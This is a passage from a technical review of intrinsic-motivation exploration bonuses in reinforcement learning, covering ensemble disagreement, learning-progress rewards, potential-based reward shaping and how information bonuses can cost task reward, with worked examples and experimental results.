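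reward = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

where fᵢ is the prediction of network i, f̄ is the average prediction and k is the number of networks. In familiar situations, all five networks have had enough data to settle on similar predictions, and the reward is small. In unfamiliar ones, their predictions still depend on their different starting weights and samples.

The networks' disagreement about random outcomes should shrink toward zero, because networks trained to minimize squared error learn to predict the average outcome. Suppose five networks each predict a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. As data accumulates, every prediction approaches 0.5. If each network simply averages its own resample of the flips, the variance of the five predictions is roughly 0.01 after 20 flips and 0.0001 after 2,000, so a bonus for disagreement fades. The squared prediction error stays near 0.25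 because each flip is either 0 or 1, so a bonus for prediction error keeps rewarding the agent for watching the coin.

Disagreement is related to information gain but isn't the same thing. If the models' predictions are normally distributed with variance v, and chance adds normal noise of variance σ², the expected information gain is

½ ln(1 + v/σ²)

With v = 1 and σ² = 1, the observation yields 0.347 nats. Raising σ² to 100 reduces this to 0.005, because the observation is then too noisy to resolve much of the disagreement. The disagreement bonus is 1 in both cases, because it measures how much the models' predictions differ and doesn't account for how much one observation would resolve the difference.

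The argument that chance averages out also requires enough data and networks that can learn the average. If random events keep producing images unlike any the networks have seen, each image is a new input for the next prediction, and the networks' predictions may continue to differ. If the networks are too small, or if training led them to different solutions, their predictions can differ permanently even for perfectly regular events.

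The bonus can also be too low. Networks of the same design can share a mistake and so agree where there is much to learn. This can happen even when their predictions are correct. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be one that always pays 0.5 or one that pays 0 or 1 at random. The average payment is 0.5 either way, so networks that predict averages agree, and the bonus is zero. But observing one payment would reveal which kind of machine it is, a gain of 0.693 nats.

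### The disagreement experiments

Pathak and colleagues first checked the argument about chance with pictures of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 always led to another 0, while a picture of a 1 led to a randomly chosen digit from 2 to 9. After enough examples, disagreement fell almost to zero for both. The error in predicting the random transitions stayed higher, so an agent rewarded for prediction error would have preferred them indefinitely.

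They then trained agents on Atari games without any reward from the game, using the score only to judge how well the agents explored. On the standard games, which involve little chance, disagreement did as well as earlier bonuses or slightly better. It outperformed the earlier methods on versions with "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, and outperformed prediction error in a maze with a television showing random images. Estimating uncertainty from a single network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, worked less well than training five separate networks.

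Because the reward formula doesn't contain the observed next state, the algorithm can calculate from the models alone how a small change in the action would change the reward. It can then adjust the policy directly instead of by trial and error. Pathak and colleagues demonstrated this only over short horizons, because models that predict many steps ahead are hard to train.

They used the direct method on a real robot arm with three objects on a table in front of it. After 700 interactions, they tested the arm on new objects. It touched an object in about 67% of its actions, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for a policy trained on prediction error. However, the prediction-error policy was trained with REINFORCE, a trial-and-error algorithm, instead of the direct method. In a simulated version, the direct method learned about ten times faster than REINFORCE even when both maximized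 disagreement. Much of the gap on the real robot may therefore come from the training method rather than the reward.

### Later replacements

Hafner and colleagues group VIME with two later methods, MAX and Plan2Explore, because all three reward information gain about the parameters of a model. This objective has outlasted VIME's way of estimating it and remains standard in statistics, where *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) defines the value of an experiment as the improvement in a forecast's score.

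One problem with ensembles is their size. In *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the disagreement method needed 26.47 million parameters for its dynamics models, while methods based on prediction error needed 2.65 million. Ensembles also need a lot of data before their members' predictions about noise converge. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, argue that bonuses based on uncertainty eventually fade for random sources, but only after noise has dominated early exploration.

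Their replacement, Learning Progress Monitoring, rewards improvement in the predictions, as Schmidhuber's 1991 method did. It trains a dynamics model and a second network that predicts how large the previous version of the dynamics model's error would have been. The reward is

predicted log error of the old model − log error of the current model

If the squared error in a situation has fallen from 0.4 to 0.1, the reward is ln 4, or 1.39. If the error comes entirely from chance and stays at 0.25, the reward is zero, so the agent doesn't need to work out separately how much of its error is due to chance.

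Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include independent normal noise, that an idealized form of this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the proven result is weaker than that, because a larger reward could still come with a smaller gain. They tested the method on noisy digits, a three-dimensional maze and Atari games. It explored more of the maze and earned more task reward in Atari than the bonuses they compared it with. Their list of earlier methods includes ensemble disagreement but not VIME.

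No single information reward was standard by late 2026. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) reviews information gain and learning progress alongside rewards for acquiring varied skills and for control over what happens next. With any one of these rewards, an agent can settle into behaviour that stops producing anything new. Belikov therefore proposes combining several in environments with limited resources, where an agent can't keep repeating one routine. The proposal is a plan for experiments, and the paper does not yet report results.

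## When an information bonus leaves the best behaviour unchanged

Adding an information reward to the task reward may change which policy is best. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell identified a form of added reward that never changes the best policy, and proved that any other form changes it in some tasks. They were studying reward shaping, which means adding rewards that guide an agent towards its goal. Later researchers extended the result to rewards for information.

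### Rewards that cancel out

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper of the same title, describes a bicycle that has to move along a row of positions to reach a goal. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1. Riding forward and back then gains 1 per round trip, so without discounting, doing this forever is better than reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when an agent learning to ride a bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

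The cure is to subtract 3 units for each move away from the goal, so that a round trip costs 2 units, as it did originally. In general, the designer gives each situation s a number φ(s), its potential, and adds this reward to each step:

γφ(next state) − φ(state)

This is potential-based shaping. Over a whole sequence of steps, the added rewards come to

[γφ₁ − φ₀] + γ[γφ₂ − φ₁] + γ²[γφ₃ − φ₂] + … = −φ₀

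Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, with the same weight. In an endless sequence with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, only −φ₀ remains. The agent's actions can't affect φ₀, so every policy loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

The added reward can still change how fast an agent learns. Many algorithms keep a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that shaping has the same effect on such an algorithm as raising its initial estimates for each situation by the potential φ(s). The ideal potential is the true value of each situation, which would leave the agent very little to learn. Wiewiora warns that a bad potential can slow learning, because an agent whose initial estimates are too low may take an extremely long time to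 find the goal.

### From situations to beliefs

An information bonus depends on what the agent has learned as well as where it is, so a potential that depends only on the agent's situation can't express it. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues used potentials that measure the quality of an agent's beliefs to improve planning over short horizons. In *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Lim and colleagues proposed potentials for agents that learn a model of their environment. Lidayan and colleagues proved a general theorem for potentials φ(h) that can depend on the agent's entire history h.

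Their theorem covers learning algorithms, which are policies for the Bayes-adaptive problem because they choose an action for each history. An added reward leaves the best algorithm unchanged in every problem if and only if it has the form γφ(h′) − φ(h), where h is the current history and h′ is the history after the next step. The "if" part follows from the same cancelling sum.

For the "only if" part, suppose that at some point the bonus for action A is 1 unit higher than the potential form allows. We can then construct a task in which action B earns half a unit more task reward than A. B is the better action, but with the bonus, A scores half a unit higher.

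An agent that already plans optimally over its own future learning therefore behaves the same with or without such a bonus. The bonus can help only while a designer or a training process is still searching for a good algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues also prove that an algorithm that is within a given distance of optimal with the bonus is within the same distance of optimal without it.

### A tax on remaining uncertainty

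The usual reward for information gain doesn't quite have the potential form. Let H(h) be the entropy of the agent's beliefs after history h, and let φ = −H, so that greater certainty means a higher potential. A bonus equal to the fall in entropy is φ(h′) − φ(h), without the factor γ. It can be rewritten as

φ(h′) − φ(h) = [γφ(h′) − φ(h)] − (1 − γ)H(h′)

The part in square brackets has no effect on the best policy. If η is the weight of the bonus, the agent therefore acts as if its reward were

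task reward − η(1 − γ)H(h′)

In effect, part of the bonus penalises the agent at every step for its remaining uncertainty. This is the part that makes information a terminal value, because the agent will give up task reward to reduce the penalty even when the information is useless for the task.

The drawer, whose 3 bits are of no use for the task, shows the difference. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, the two versions of the bonus have these discounted totals:

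| When the agent opens the drawer | Plain information gain | Potential form |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 3 | 3 |
| Second step | 2.7 | 3 |
| Tenth step | 1.16 | 3 |
| Never | 0 | 3 |

In potential form, the agent receives 0.3 units for every step on which the drawer stays shut, which exactly makes up for the delay. If the agent earns 1 unit of task reward per step and has to miss one step to open the drawer, it opens the drawer under the plain bonus whenever η is above 1/3, but never under the potential form, however large η is.

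On average, Bayesian surprise equals the reduction in entropy, so an agent that plans from its own beliefs faces the same penalty with either measure.

Raising γ towards 1 shrinks the per-step penalty on remaining entropy but not its discounted total. While the drawer stays shut, the penalty is 0.3 units per step at γ = 0.9 and 0.03 at γ = 0.99, and the discounted total is 3 units in both cases. At γ = 1 the penalty disappears from the formula, and Lidayan and colleagues note that information gain then has the potential form. But the undiscounted gains over an episode add up to the starting entropy minus the final entropy, and the final entropy depends on what the agent chose to learn.

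### When the task ends

The cancelling sum works only if the task goes on forever. If it stops after N steps, one more term is left over:

total shaping reward = γᴺφ(final state) − φ(first state)

The final state depends on the agent's actions, so this term can change the best policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two goals. The first has no reward but a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a starting point with zero potential, reaching the first is worth 1,000γ and reaching the second is worth 100 + 10γ, so the agent chooses the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

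Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The agent then gives back whatever potential it has accumulated. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last step isn't enough, because the states just before the end could have different potentials too. With φ = −H, the leftover term is a penalty for uncertainty at the end of the episode, and setting the last potential to zero removes it.

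*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) presents methods that convert a bonus into a form that leaves the best policies unchanged in tasks with episodes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) explains that, at the last step of an episode, these methods subtract all the bonus the agent has collected. They require that the bonus for a step not depend on the agent's later actions.

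Lidayan and colleagues object to cancelling an information bonus, because what an agent learns in one episode can still be useful in the next. Cancelling it makes sense only if the agent's knowledge becomes worthless when the episode ends.

### A guarantee for the final policy

Lidayan and colleagues have a second theorem for the many designers who care mainly about how well a policy performs after training. It doesn't require resetting the potential after each episode, but the potential must be bounded and never decrease during training. Then, for any margin ε, there is a point in training after which a policy that maximizes task reward plus bonus comes within ε of the best possible task reward.

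This is because a quantity that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually almost stop rising. The agent can change an episode's total bonus only by changing the potential at the end. Once the potential can rise by less than ε under the policy the agent follows, the bonus can't make up for losing more than ε of task reward.

This guarantee is weaker than the one for learning algorithms because it doesn't specify when the safe point arrives or limit how much task reward the agent gives up before then. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. If an episode ends early, the designer has to add the bonus for the missing steps to the last reward.

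Lidayan and colleagues list information gain among the bonuses that naturally meet the conditions, but the potential φ = −H can decrease. In the two-box example, if the 80% test points left, the entropy of the agent's beliefs falls from 0.971 bits to 0.592. If a second such test points right, the entropy returns to 0.971. Defining φ with the lowest entropy reached so far, instead of the current entropy, would prevent this decrease. When the unknown quantity is continuous, like the bias of a coin, entropy has no lower limit, so the designer would also have to cap φ.

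Prediction error also rises and falls. Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing a prediction-error bonus with two potentials. One measures how unfamiliar the current situation is to a fixed model, and the other measures the best accuracy the agent's own model has reached on a fixed set of transitions.

### Three experiments

Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem about learning algorithms on a two-armed bandit problem with ten pulls. One arm pays with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. They used a method called A2C to train a neural network on many such problems, so that the network itself became a learning algorithm. Early in training, the network switched arms too often, so they added a reward that favoured exploitation, based on how often the network had pulled the first arm that paid.

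Using this count as a potential, with its value set to zero after the tenth pull, helped the network lose less reward early in training, and the network still reached the best strategy. When the count was used as a direct reward instead, the network kept pulling the first arm that paid, even when later pulls showed it was the bad one. An agent that switches arms after each failure gets its first payment from the bad arm in about 6% of problems.

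The second experiment had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 units on every pull. The learner was DQN, a standard algorithm, which here began with random pulls and gradually made fewer of them. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far. With γ = 0.9 and n levers tried, pulling an old lever brings −0.1n and pulling a new one brings 0.9 − 0.1n, so a new lever always brings 0.9 more at that moment. Each new lever also lowers every later reward by 0.1, a total discounted loss of 0.9. An agent that planned over its whole history would therefore gain nothing from the bonus, but DQN doesn't plan this way.

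Averaged over 32 runs, DQN tried more levers with the potential-based bonus than without it, and still settled on the rewarded lever. Another version received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls, and it kept switching between the rewarded lever and others, partly because that bonus was so large. Pulling ten different levers in ten pulls earns at least 23 units per pull, while the rewarded lever gives 10. With a tenth of the weight, always pulling the rewarded lever would have been best. The potential-based bonus doesn't need this tuning, because it is the same for every lever once the agent has tried them all.

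The third experiment used a version of Mountain Car in which the car must first back up the opposite slope to gain the momentum to reach a flag on a hill. The reward is −1 per step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues used the learning algorithm PPO and ran each version ten times.

| Added reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance from the bottom of the valley | The car went further early on, then learned to avoid the flag |
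| Potential equal to the current distance | The best policy stayed the same, but learning was no faster |
| Potential equal to the greatest distance so far, smoothed | The car learned to reach the flag sooner |

With the plain distance reward, reaching the flag ended the episode, which stopped further rewards. The researchers multiplied the distance by 4, so the reward for any step more than 0.25 units from the bottom exceeded the step penalty. They suggest that the second version didn't help because the car loses shaping reward whenever it rolls back down, which it has to do to build momentum. The greatest distance so far never decreases and is limited by the width of the track, so it meets the conditions of the second theorem.

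These tasks are small, and the researchers chose potentials that suited them. The second version of Mountain Car shows that a potential can be harmless without helping.

### Fading the bonus out

Most bonuses in use don't have the potential form. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, point this out for two common ones, E3B and NovelD. E3B rewards observations unlike those earlier in the episode and resets every episode, so it never fades. They tested it on a task in which agents must find and remember an invisible path. When the only reward was for success, E3B raised the success rate of one type of memory network, RetNet, from 16% to 56%. When the task also rewarded progress along the path, E3B lowered RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61%. It hurt four of the five types of memory network they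 tested. These results don't show whether E3B changed the best policy or only made it harder to learn.

A simple safeguard is to shrink the weight of the bonus during training. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the schedule

βₜ = β₀(1 − ρ)ᵗ

where βₜ is the weight at training step t and ρ is the decay rate. With ρ = 0.00001, the weight halves about every 69,000 steps. As the weight approaches zero, so does the incentive to sacrifice task reward.

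The decay rate is hard to choose. *Go Beyond Imagination* (2023) reports that in a maze of twelve rooms, a decay rate of one in a million was too fast, because the bonus had almost disappeared before the agent found any goal. Half that rate was too slow, because the bonus still distracted the agent late in training. The right schedule depends on how long the agent takes to find the task reward, which the designer usually doesn't know beforehand.

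Past bonuses can also affect the agent after their weight is lowered. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that they persist in the agent's estimates of how valuable its actions are, so it may continue to explore too much or move back and forth between neighbouring states.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) instead adjust the bonus's weight automatically in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. They found that bonuses distract agents on easy tasks, where agents trained on task reward alone do better. Their method, EIPO, lowers the weight when exploration is unnecessary and raises it when the agent needs to explore.

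Some bonuses fade without a schedule. Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses for information gain go to zero once the agent is certain enough about its environment's dynamics and rewards. But such a bonus fades only as the agent learns, so in an environment full of irrelevant facts, the agent may spend a long time learning them before the bonus fades. The proof also doesn't cover rescaling like VIME's, which keeps the typical bonus the same size.

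### A separate policy for exploring

A designer can also train two policies, one that explores for the information reward and one that performs the task. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) did this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* with a two-phase system called Plan2Explore.

1. During exploration, the system trains a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from each action. Five smaller networks also predict the next observation, and the exploring policy receives their disagreement as its only reward. This policy trains on sequences that the world model imagines, then acts in the real environment to collect new data.
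2. The designer then supplies a task reward. The system learns to predict this reward from the stored data and trains a new policy inside the world model to maximize it.

The second policy never receives the information reward, so it has no incentive to seek information for its own sake. Planning ahead also lets the exploring policy head for places where it predicts disagreement. A version that could look only one step beyond situations it had already visited did worse.

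Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or hop, with camera images as the only input. They ran each experiment with three random seeds. Even without any practice on the task, the second policy came close to Dreamer, a similar system that had received task rewards throughout training. On one hopping task it did better than Dreamer. In another test, the system explored for 1,000 episodes, practised the task for 100 to 150 more, and eventually matched Dreamer on every task.

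Plan2Explore's data were also useful for several tasks. The researchers trained Dreamer to make a two-legged robot run forward, then used its data to train policies for running backward and flipping in either direction. These policies did about as badly as policies trained on data from random actions, while Plan2Explore did well on all three tasks.

The separation protects the second policy's objective, but it doesn't ensure that the world model is accurate where the task requires it. The exploring policy ignores the task, so in a large environment it may collect data that have little to do with the task. The second policy may then be best only according to a world model that is wrong about the parts that matter. The exploring policy also acts in the real environment, so if it breaks something or wastes a scarce opportunity, the second policy can't undo the damage. If there were time for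 only one look, the exploring policy would open the drawer, and the second policy would have to choose a box without information about where the prize is.

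## Where the two kinds of agent act differently

Suppose an observation costs an agent c units of task reward. An agent that wants information only as a means makes the observation when its VOI is greater than c. An agent that also receives a bonus of η units per bit makes it when

VOI + η × expected bits > c

The two agents therefore act differently exactly when c lies between VOI and VOI + η × expected bits. In that range, only the agent with the bonus looks, and it loses c − VOI units of task reward on average by doing so. Both agents look when c is below the range, and neither looks when c is above it.

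### Prices for the boxes and the drawer

With η = 1, these are the highest prices each agent would pay for a single look before it opens a box:

| Look | Expected bits | Highest price without a bonus (VOI) | Highest price with a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% test | 0.028 | 0 | 0.028 |
| 80% test | 0.268 | 2 | 2.268 |
| Perfect test | 0.971 | 4 | 4.971 |
| Drawer | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The gap between the two prices depends only on η and the number of bits, so it is widest for the drawer, which provides the most bits. If opening the drawer costs 1 unit, the agent with the bonus opens it when η exceeds 1/3. The agents can also act differently when the information is useful. At a price of 4.5 units, an agent with η = 1 runs the perfect test and ends up with 5.5 units, although it could have expected 6 from opening the left box without testing.

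The bonus can make the two agents act differently only through bits that the agent wouldn't otherwise get. In the table, the bonus covers looks but not opening a box. If it covered both, the perfect test would add no bits, because opening either box reveals where the prize was. Both agents would then pay at most 4 for the test, but they would still disagree about the drawer.

When there is time for only one look, an agent that opens the drawer can't run the test. The threshold of about 1.97 for choosing the drawer assumes that neither look reduces task reward. If running the test reduces it by 3 units and opening the drawer still doesn't reduce it, the threshold drops to about 0.49. The test's net gain is then only 1 unit of task reward instead of 4, so the agent gives up less by choosing the drawer.

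### Facts that change no decision

The drawer is the simplest case where the two kinds of agent act differently, since no decision depends on the card. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of watching television, which has no value if nothing on the screen can help the agent get more reward. Exploring a part of a maze that holds no reward still has value, because it leaves a smaller area to search.

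An agent gives up little task reward by opening one drawer, but it can give up a lot by opening many. Suppose there are 1,000 drawers, each with its own card, and opening one takes a step that would otherwise have earned the agent 1 unit. Given enough time and no discounting, an agent with η above 1/3 opens all of them and loses 1,000 units of task reward, while an agent without a bonus opens none.

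Useful information also loses its value if it arrives after the last decision. Suppose the agent has made its final choice of box, but nobody has opened the box yet. The perfect test still yields 0.971 bits, but its VOI has fallen from 4 to zero. An agent without a bonus won't give up anything for the test, while one with a bonus will give up as much as 0.971η.

The same thing happens on the last pull of a bandit problem. If a known arm gives 0.6 and an unknown arm is equally likely to give 1 or 0, the unknown arm has an expected reward of 0.5 and yields 1 bit. The result can't improve any later pull, but an agent with η above 0.1 pulls the unknown arm anyway. VOI falls as the end approaches, but a fixed reward per bit doesn't depend on how many pulls are left.

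### Leaving a solved task

Once an agent knows everything about its task, any further information bonus has to come from somewhere else. The caterpillar on the weed shows how large a bonus it takes to draw an agent away. Eating on the weed brings 21 units per step, so with a discount factor of 0.8, staying there is worth 105. Checking the bush is worth about 100.5, so a caterpillar that maximizes task reward stays. Its first bite at the bush, one step after it sets out, would yield 0.469 bits, so a bonus of more than about 12 units per bit would make it leave.

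Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, gives a general reason for this kind of distraction. In active inference, a theory of behaviour that originated in neuroscience, an agent's objective adds expected information gain to a measure of how well its observations match its preferences. The expected task reward from a good choice is a convex function of the agent's beliefs, so it tends to be higher when the agent is more certain, whereas expected information gain is concave and tends to be higher when the agent is less certain.

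For example, suppose an agent is 90% sure which of two boxes holds the prize, and someone offers to swap them for a new pair it knows nothing about. Keeping the old pair is worth 9 units and yields 0.469 bits when the agent opens a box. The new pair is worth 5 units and yields 1 bit. An agent without a bonus refuses the swap, but an agent with η above about 7.5 accepts it.

### Information that would hurt

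VOI can be negative when an observation changes how others behave or leads the agent to reason badly. The two kinds of agent can then act differently even when the observation is free. In Osborne's game, Column's payoff falls from 2 to 0.3 if Row knows that Column will learn the state before choosing. Learning the state provides 1 bit of information, so Column chooses to learn it if given a bonus of more than 1.7 units per bit. Row's payoff then falls from 2 to 1.

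### Danger that cannot be undone

A bonus can also lead an agent to risk permanent harm. In the bandit problem where the unknown arm may be a trap, pulling a trap breaks both arms for good. If the probability of a trap is 0.5 and 10 pulls remain, trying the unknown arm is worth 5 units and avoiding it is worth 6. The first pull yields 1 bit, so an agent with η above 1 takes the risk. With 100 pulls left, η would have to exceed 10 for the agent to take it.

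Other agents take such risks no matter how much they could lose. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents one called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Inq usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes it takes a step from an "expedition", a plan that maximizes expected information gain over a fixed number of steps. The more information an expedition is expected to yield, the more likely Inq is to follow it, up to a maximum probability that is lower for longer expeditions.

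Inq's beliefs start with finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring approaches zero. Exploration can become rarer without ever ending. For example, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps, and the total grows without limit.

Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal, meaning that in every computable environment, its performance approaches, with probability 1, the best still achievable. They then proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* that for any agent with this property, with probability 1, every conceivable event eventually happens or becomes inaccessible.

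An event remains accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable plan of limited length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. The theorem also needs the No Heaven assumption, that the real environment never offers the agent near-maximal reward forever. The environment must be computable, and it doesn't restart after a mistake.

The proof uses the result that an asymptotically optimal agent must try everything. If the agent stopped trying some plan while it still had chances to, it could never distinguish its real environment from one where the next attempt would bring maximal reward forever. It would act the same way in both and, by the No Heaven assumption, keep getting less than the maximum reward in the second. Since that environment is also computable, the agent would not be asymptotically optimal.

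If each attempt at a plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent survives 100 attempts with probability at most 0.37 and 500 with probability at most 0.007. It avoids eventual destruction only if such opportunities stop arising. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of these opportunities incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself.

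They prove a similar result for agents whose performance approaches the optimum only on average over time, provided that dangerous opportunities make up a lasting share of the agent's steps. They also note that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, try everything even in environments that violate the No Heaven assumption.

A Bayes-optimal agent can refuse a risky action because it weights the imagined reward by its probability. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 units per step, and the action leads to 1 unit per step forever with probability w, destroys the agent with probability p, and otherwise changes nothing. If we ignore the step spent on the attempt, trying changes the expected reward by 0.4w − 0.6p per later step, so the agent refuses whenever w is less than 1.5p. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying however small w becomes. One of the researchers recalls wondering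 as a child whether people could fly if they jumped from high enough, but never testing it.

Cohen and colleagues also ran simulations on a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps. An agent that left exploration to a mentor did better than all three and better than the mentor, to whom it handed control on about 7% of steps. This agent had an advantage because the mentor knew where the traps were. The comparison didn't include a Bayes-optimal agent.

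The theorem doesn't cover every agent with an information bonus. An agent that plans ahead to maximize the sum of task reward and bonus can decide that a risk is too great, partly because it would learn nothing more if it were destroyed.

### What bonuses have cost in practice

The early measurements come from Atari games. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) added each of four bonuses to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and trained it on 60 games. Two bonuses were based on how rarely the agent had seen similar screens, and two on prediction error. The baseline had no bonus and explored by making occasional random moves. The paper chose the weight of each bonus to suit Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare.

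| Game | Score without a bonus | Range of scores with the four bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 2,796 to 5,199 |
| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,186 to 27,028 |
| Chopper Command | 12,578 | 2,675 to 12,396 |
| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 to 1,442 |
| Up 'n Down | 38,976 | 14,959 to 24,751 |

All four bonuses helped on Montezuma's Revenge and hurt on Up 'n Down, where rewards are frequent. They also hurt on Gravitar, which researchers had classed as hard to explore. Over all 60 games, losses on some roughly matched the gains on a few others. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019), an earlier and smaller comparison, concluded that bonuses typically hurt performance on easier games.

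Ali Taïga and colleagues retested two of the bonuses with weights chosen on five easier games instead, and this conclusion didn't change. Training for five times as long didn't help on the hard games. Adding adjustable noise to the agent's network, which leaves the reward alone, gave the most consistent improvement.

These bonuses reward novelty or prediction error, so the scores are only indirect evidence about rewards for information gain. The scores also don't show whether the bonuses changed which policy was best or just made the best policy harder to learn.

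Researchers still report that curiosity bonuses can make results worse. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds such a bonus to the training of language models, where the main reward is a score that predicts human preferences. The method normally gives the bonus only when the model picks a token (a word or piece of a word) other than the most likely one, which happens about 20% of the time. When the researchers gave the bonus on every token in a summarization task, the summaries were about as varied, but their quality score fell from 0.95 to 0.88. This experiment compares a frequent bonus with an occasional one, so it doesn't show that the occasional bonus did any harm.

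A designer can't avoid the problem by settling on one good weight. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the best weight varies between tasks and stages of training, and that a badly weighted bonus can make an agent perform worse than it would with task reward alone.

The same bonus can also help or hurt depending on the task reward. In the invisible-path task of Malegaonkar and colleagues, the E3B bonus hurt most agents when the task also rewarded progress along the path. In another version, the agent lost 1/128 of a unit of reward for each step off the path and gained 1 unit for success. Without a bonus, every type of agent learned to stay where it was safe, and none succeeded. With either of two bonuses, the agents with RetNet memory succeeded more than half the time.

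The reward for one success offset the penalty for 128 steps off the path, so learning the path was very likely worthwhile. The agents without a bonus failed to learn this. Training on task reward alone therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will value information correctly as a means to an end. One bonus was only 0.3 times the penalty per step and the other was 2.6 times the penalty, but they worked about equally well. Since the smaller bonus couldn't have offset the penalty, Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonuses worked by getting the agents moving again.

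### When the two agents agree

If an agent plans perfectly from its own beliefs, a bonus for gaining information can reduce its expected task reward by only a limited amount. The agent gives up task reward only when the bonus for the extra bits makes up for the loss, so it expects to lose at most η times the number of extra bits it collects. It can't collect more bits than the entropy of its initial beliefs. The boxes and the drawer together hold 3.971 bits, so a bonus of 0.1 units per bit can reduce the agent's expected task reward by at most about 0.4 units. In a world full of irrelevant facts, the entropy is much larger, so the limit allows much larger losses.

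A small enough bonus doesn't change the agent's choice unless plans tie on task reward. With time for one free look, only the drawer yields more bits than the perfect test, and opening it instead lowers the agent's expected task reward by 4 units. Since there are only 3.971 bits to collect, a bonus with η up to about 1 can't make up for that loss, and the exact threshold is 1.97. If looks are free and unlimited, the agent gets the same task reward whether or not it opens the drawer after running the test, so the bonus makes it do both.

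The agents may also act the same way because their actions don't affect what they learn. Malegaonkar and colleagues tested agents on a task where they see ten symbols on a fixed schedule and must repeat them in reverse order. Neither bonus changed any agent's success rate by more than 8 percentage points, and most changes were much smaller.

The two agents can rank observations differently even when every fact affects reward, because some facts can matter far more than others. They rank observations the same way if every bit is worth the same amount, as it is for a forecaster whose loss is surprise. Even then, they can disagree about how much reward to give up for an observation. If each bit is worth 1 unit of task reward, an agent without a bonus gives up at most 1 unit per bit, while an agent with a bonus of η per bit gives up as much as 1 + η.

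A bonus for gaining information can bring a badly planning agent's behaviour closer to the best plan. Wei considers an agent that updates its beliefs as it goes but plans as though it will never observe anything again. Adding information gain to this agent's reward lowers Wei's upper limit on how much task reward it loses, but the actual loss may not shrink, and the proof assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information. If an agent already plans for its future learning, its plan includes the VOI, and the bonus is an extra incentive that may distract it.

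A bonus can also be too weak to make up for poor planning. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) studies regret, the total task reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. If the weight of the information bonus doesn't grow with the number of episodes, the agent has a fixed probability of ceasing to take the best action, and its regret grows in proportion to that number. After n trials, information gain typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the error in an estimated average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus can almost disappear while bad luck still makes the best action look poor.

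If the task reward stays the same, an information bonus with a suitably growing weight has no better guarantee than a bonus based on visit counts. It has an advantage when an opponent chooses new goals after seeing what data the agent has collected. An agent that explored only for its earlier goals may then lack the data it needs, whereas information gain doesn't depend on the goal. In the example of the boxes, an agent that had opened the drawer would benefit if someone later offered a prize for naming the card. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* finds this advantage only over methods that tailor their exploration to a particular goal. An older method for problems where rewards change, which keeps a range of plausible transition probabilities, doesn't have that weakness.

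## Collecting an information reward without learning about the world

An agent can learn only so much about a fixed set of possibilities. Let θ stand for the unknown, such as which of several possible worlds the agent is in, and suppose the agent updates its beliefs exactly. The expected information gains from all its observations then add up to

total expected gain = H(θ) − average of H(θ | everything observed)

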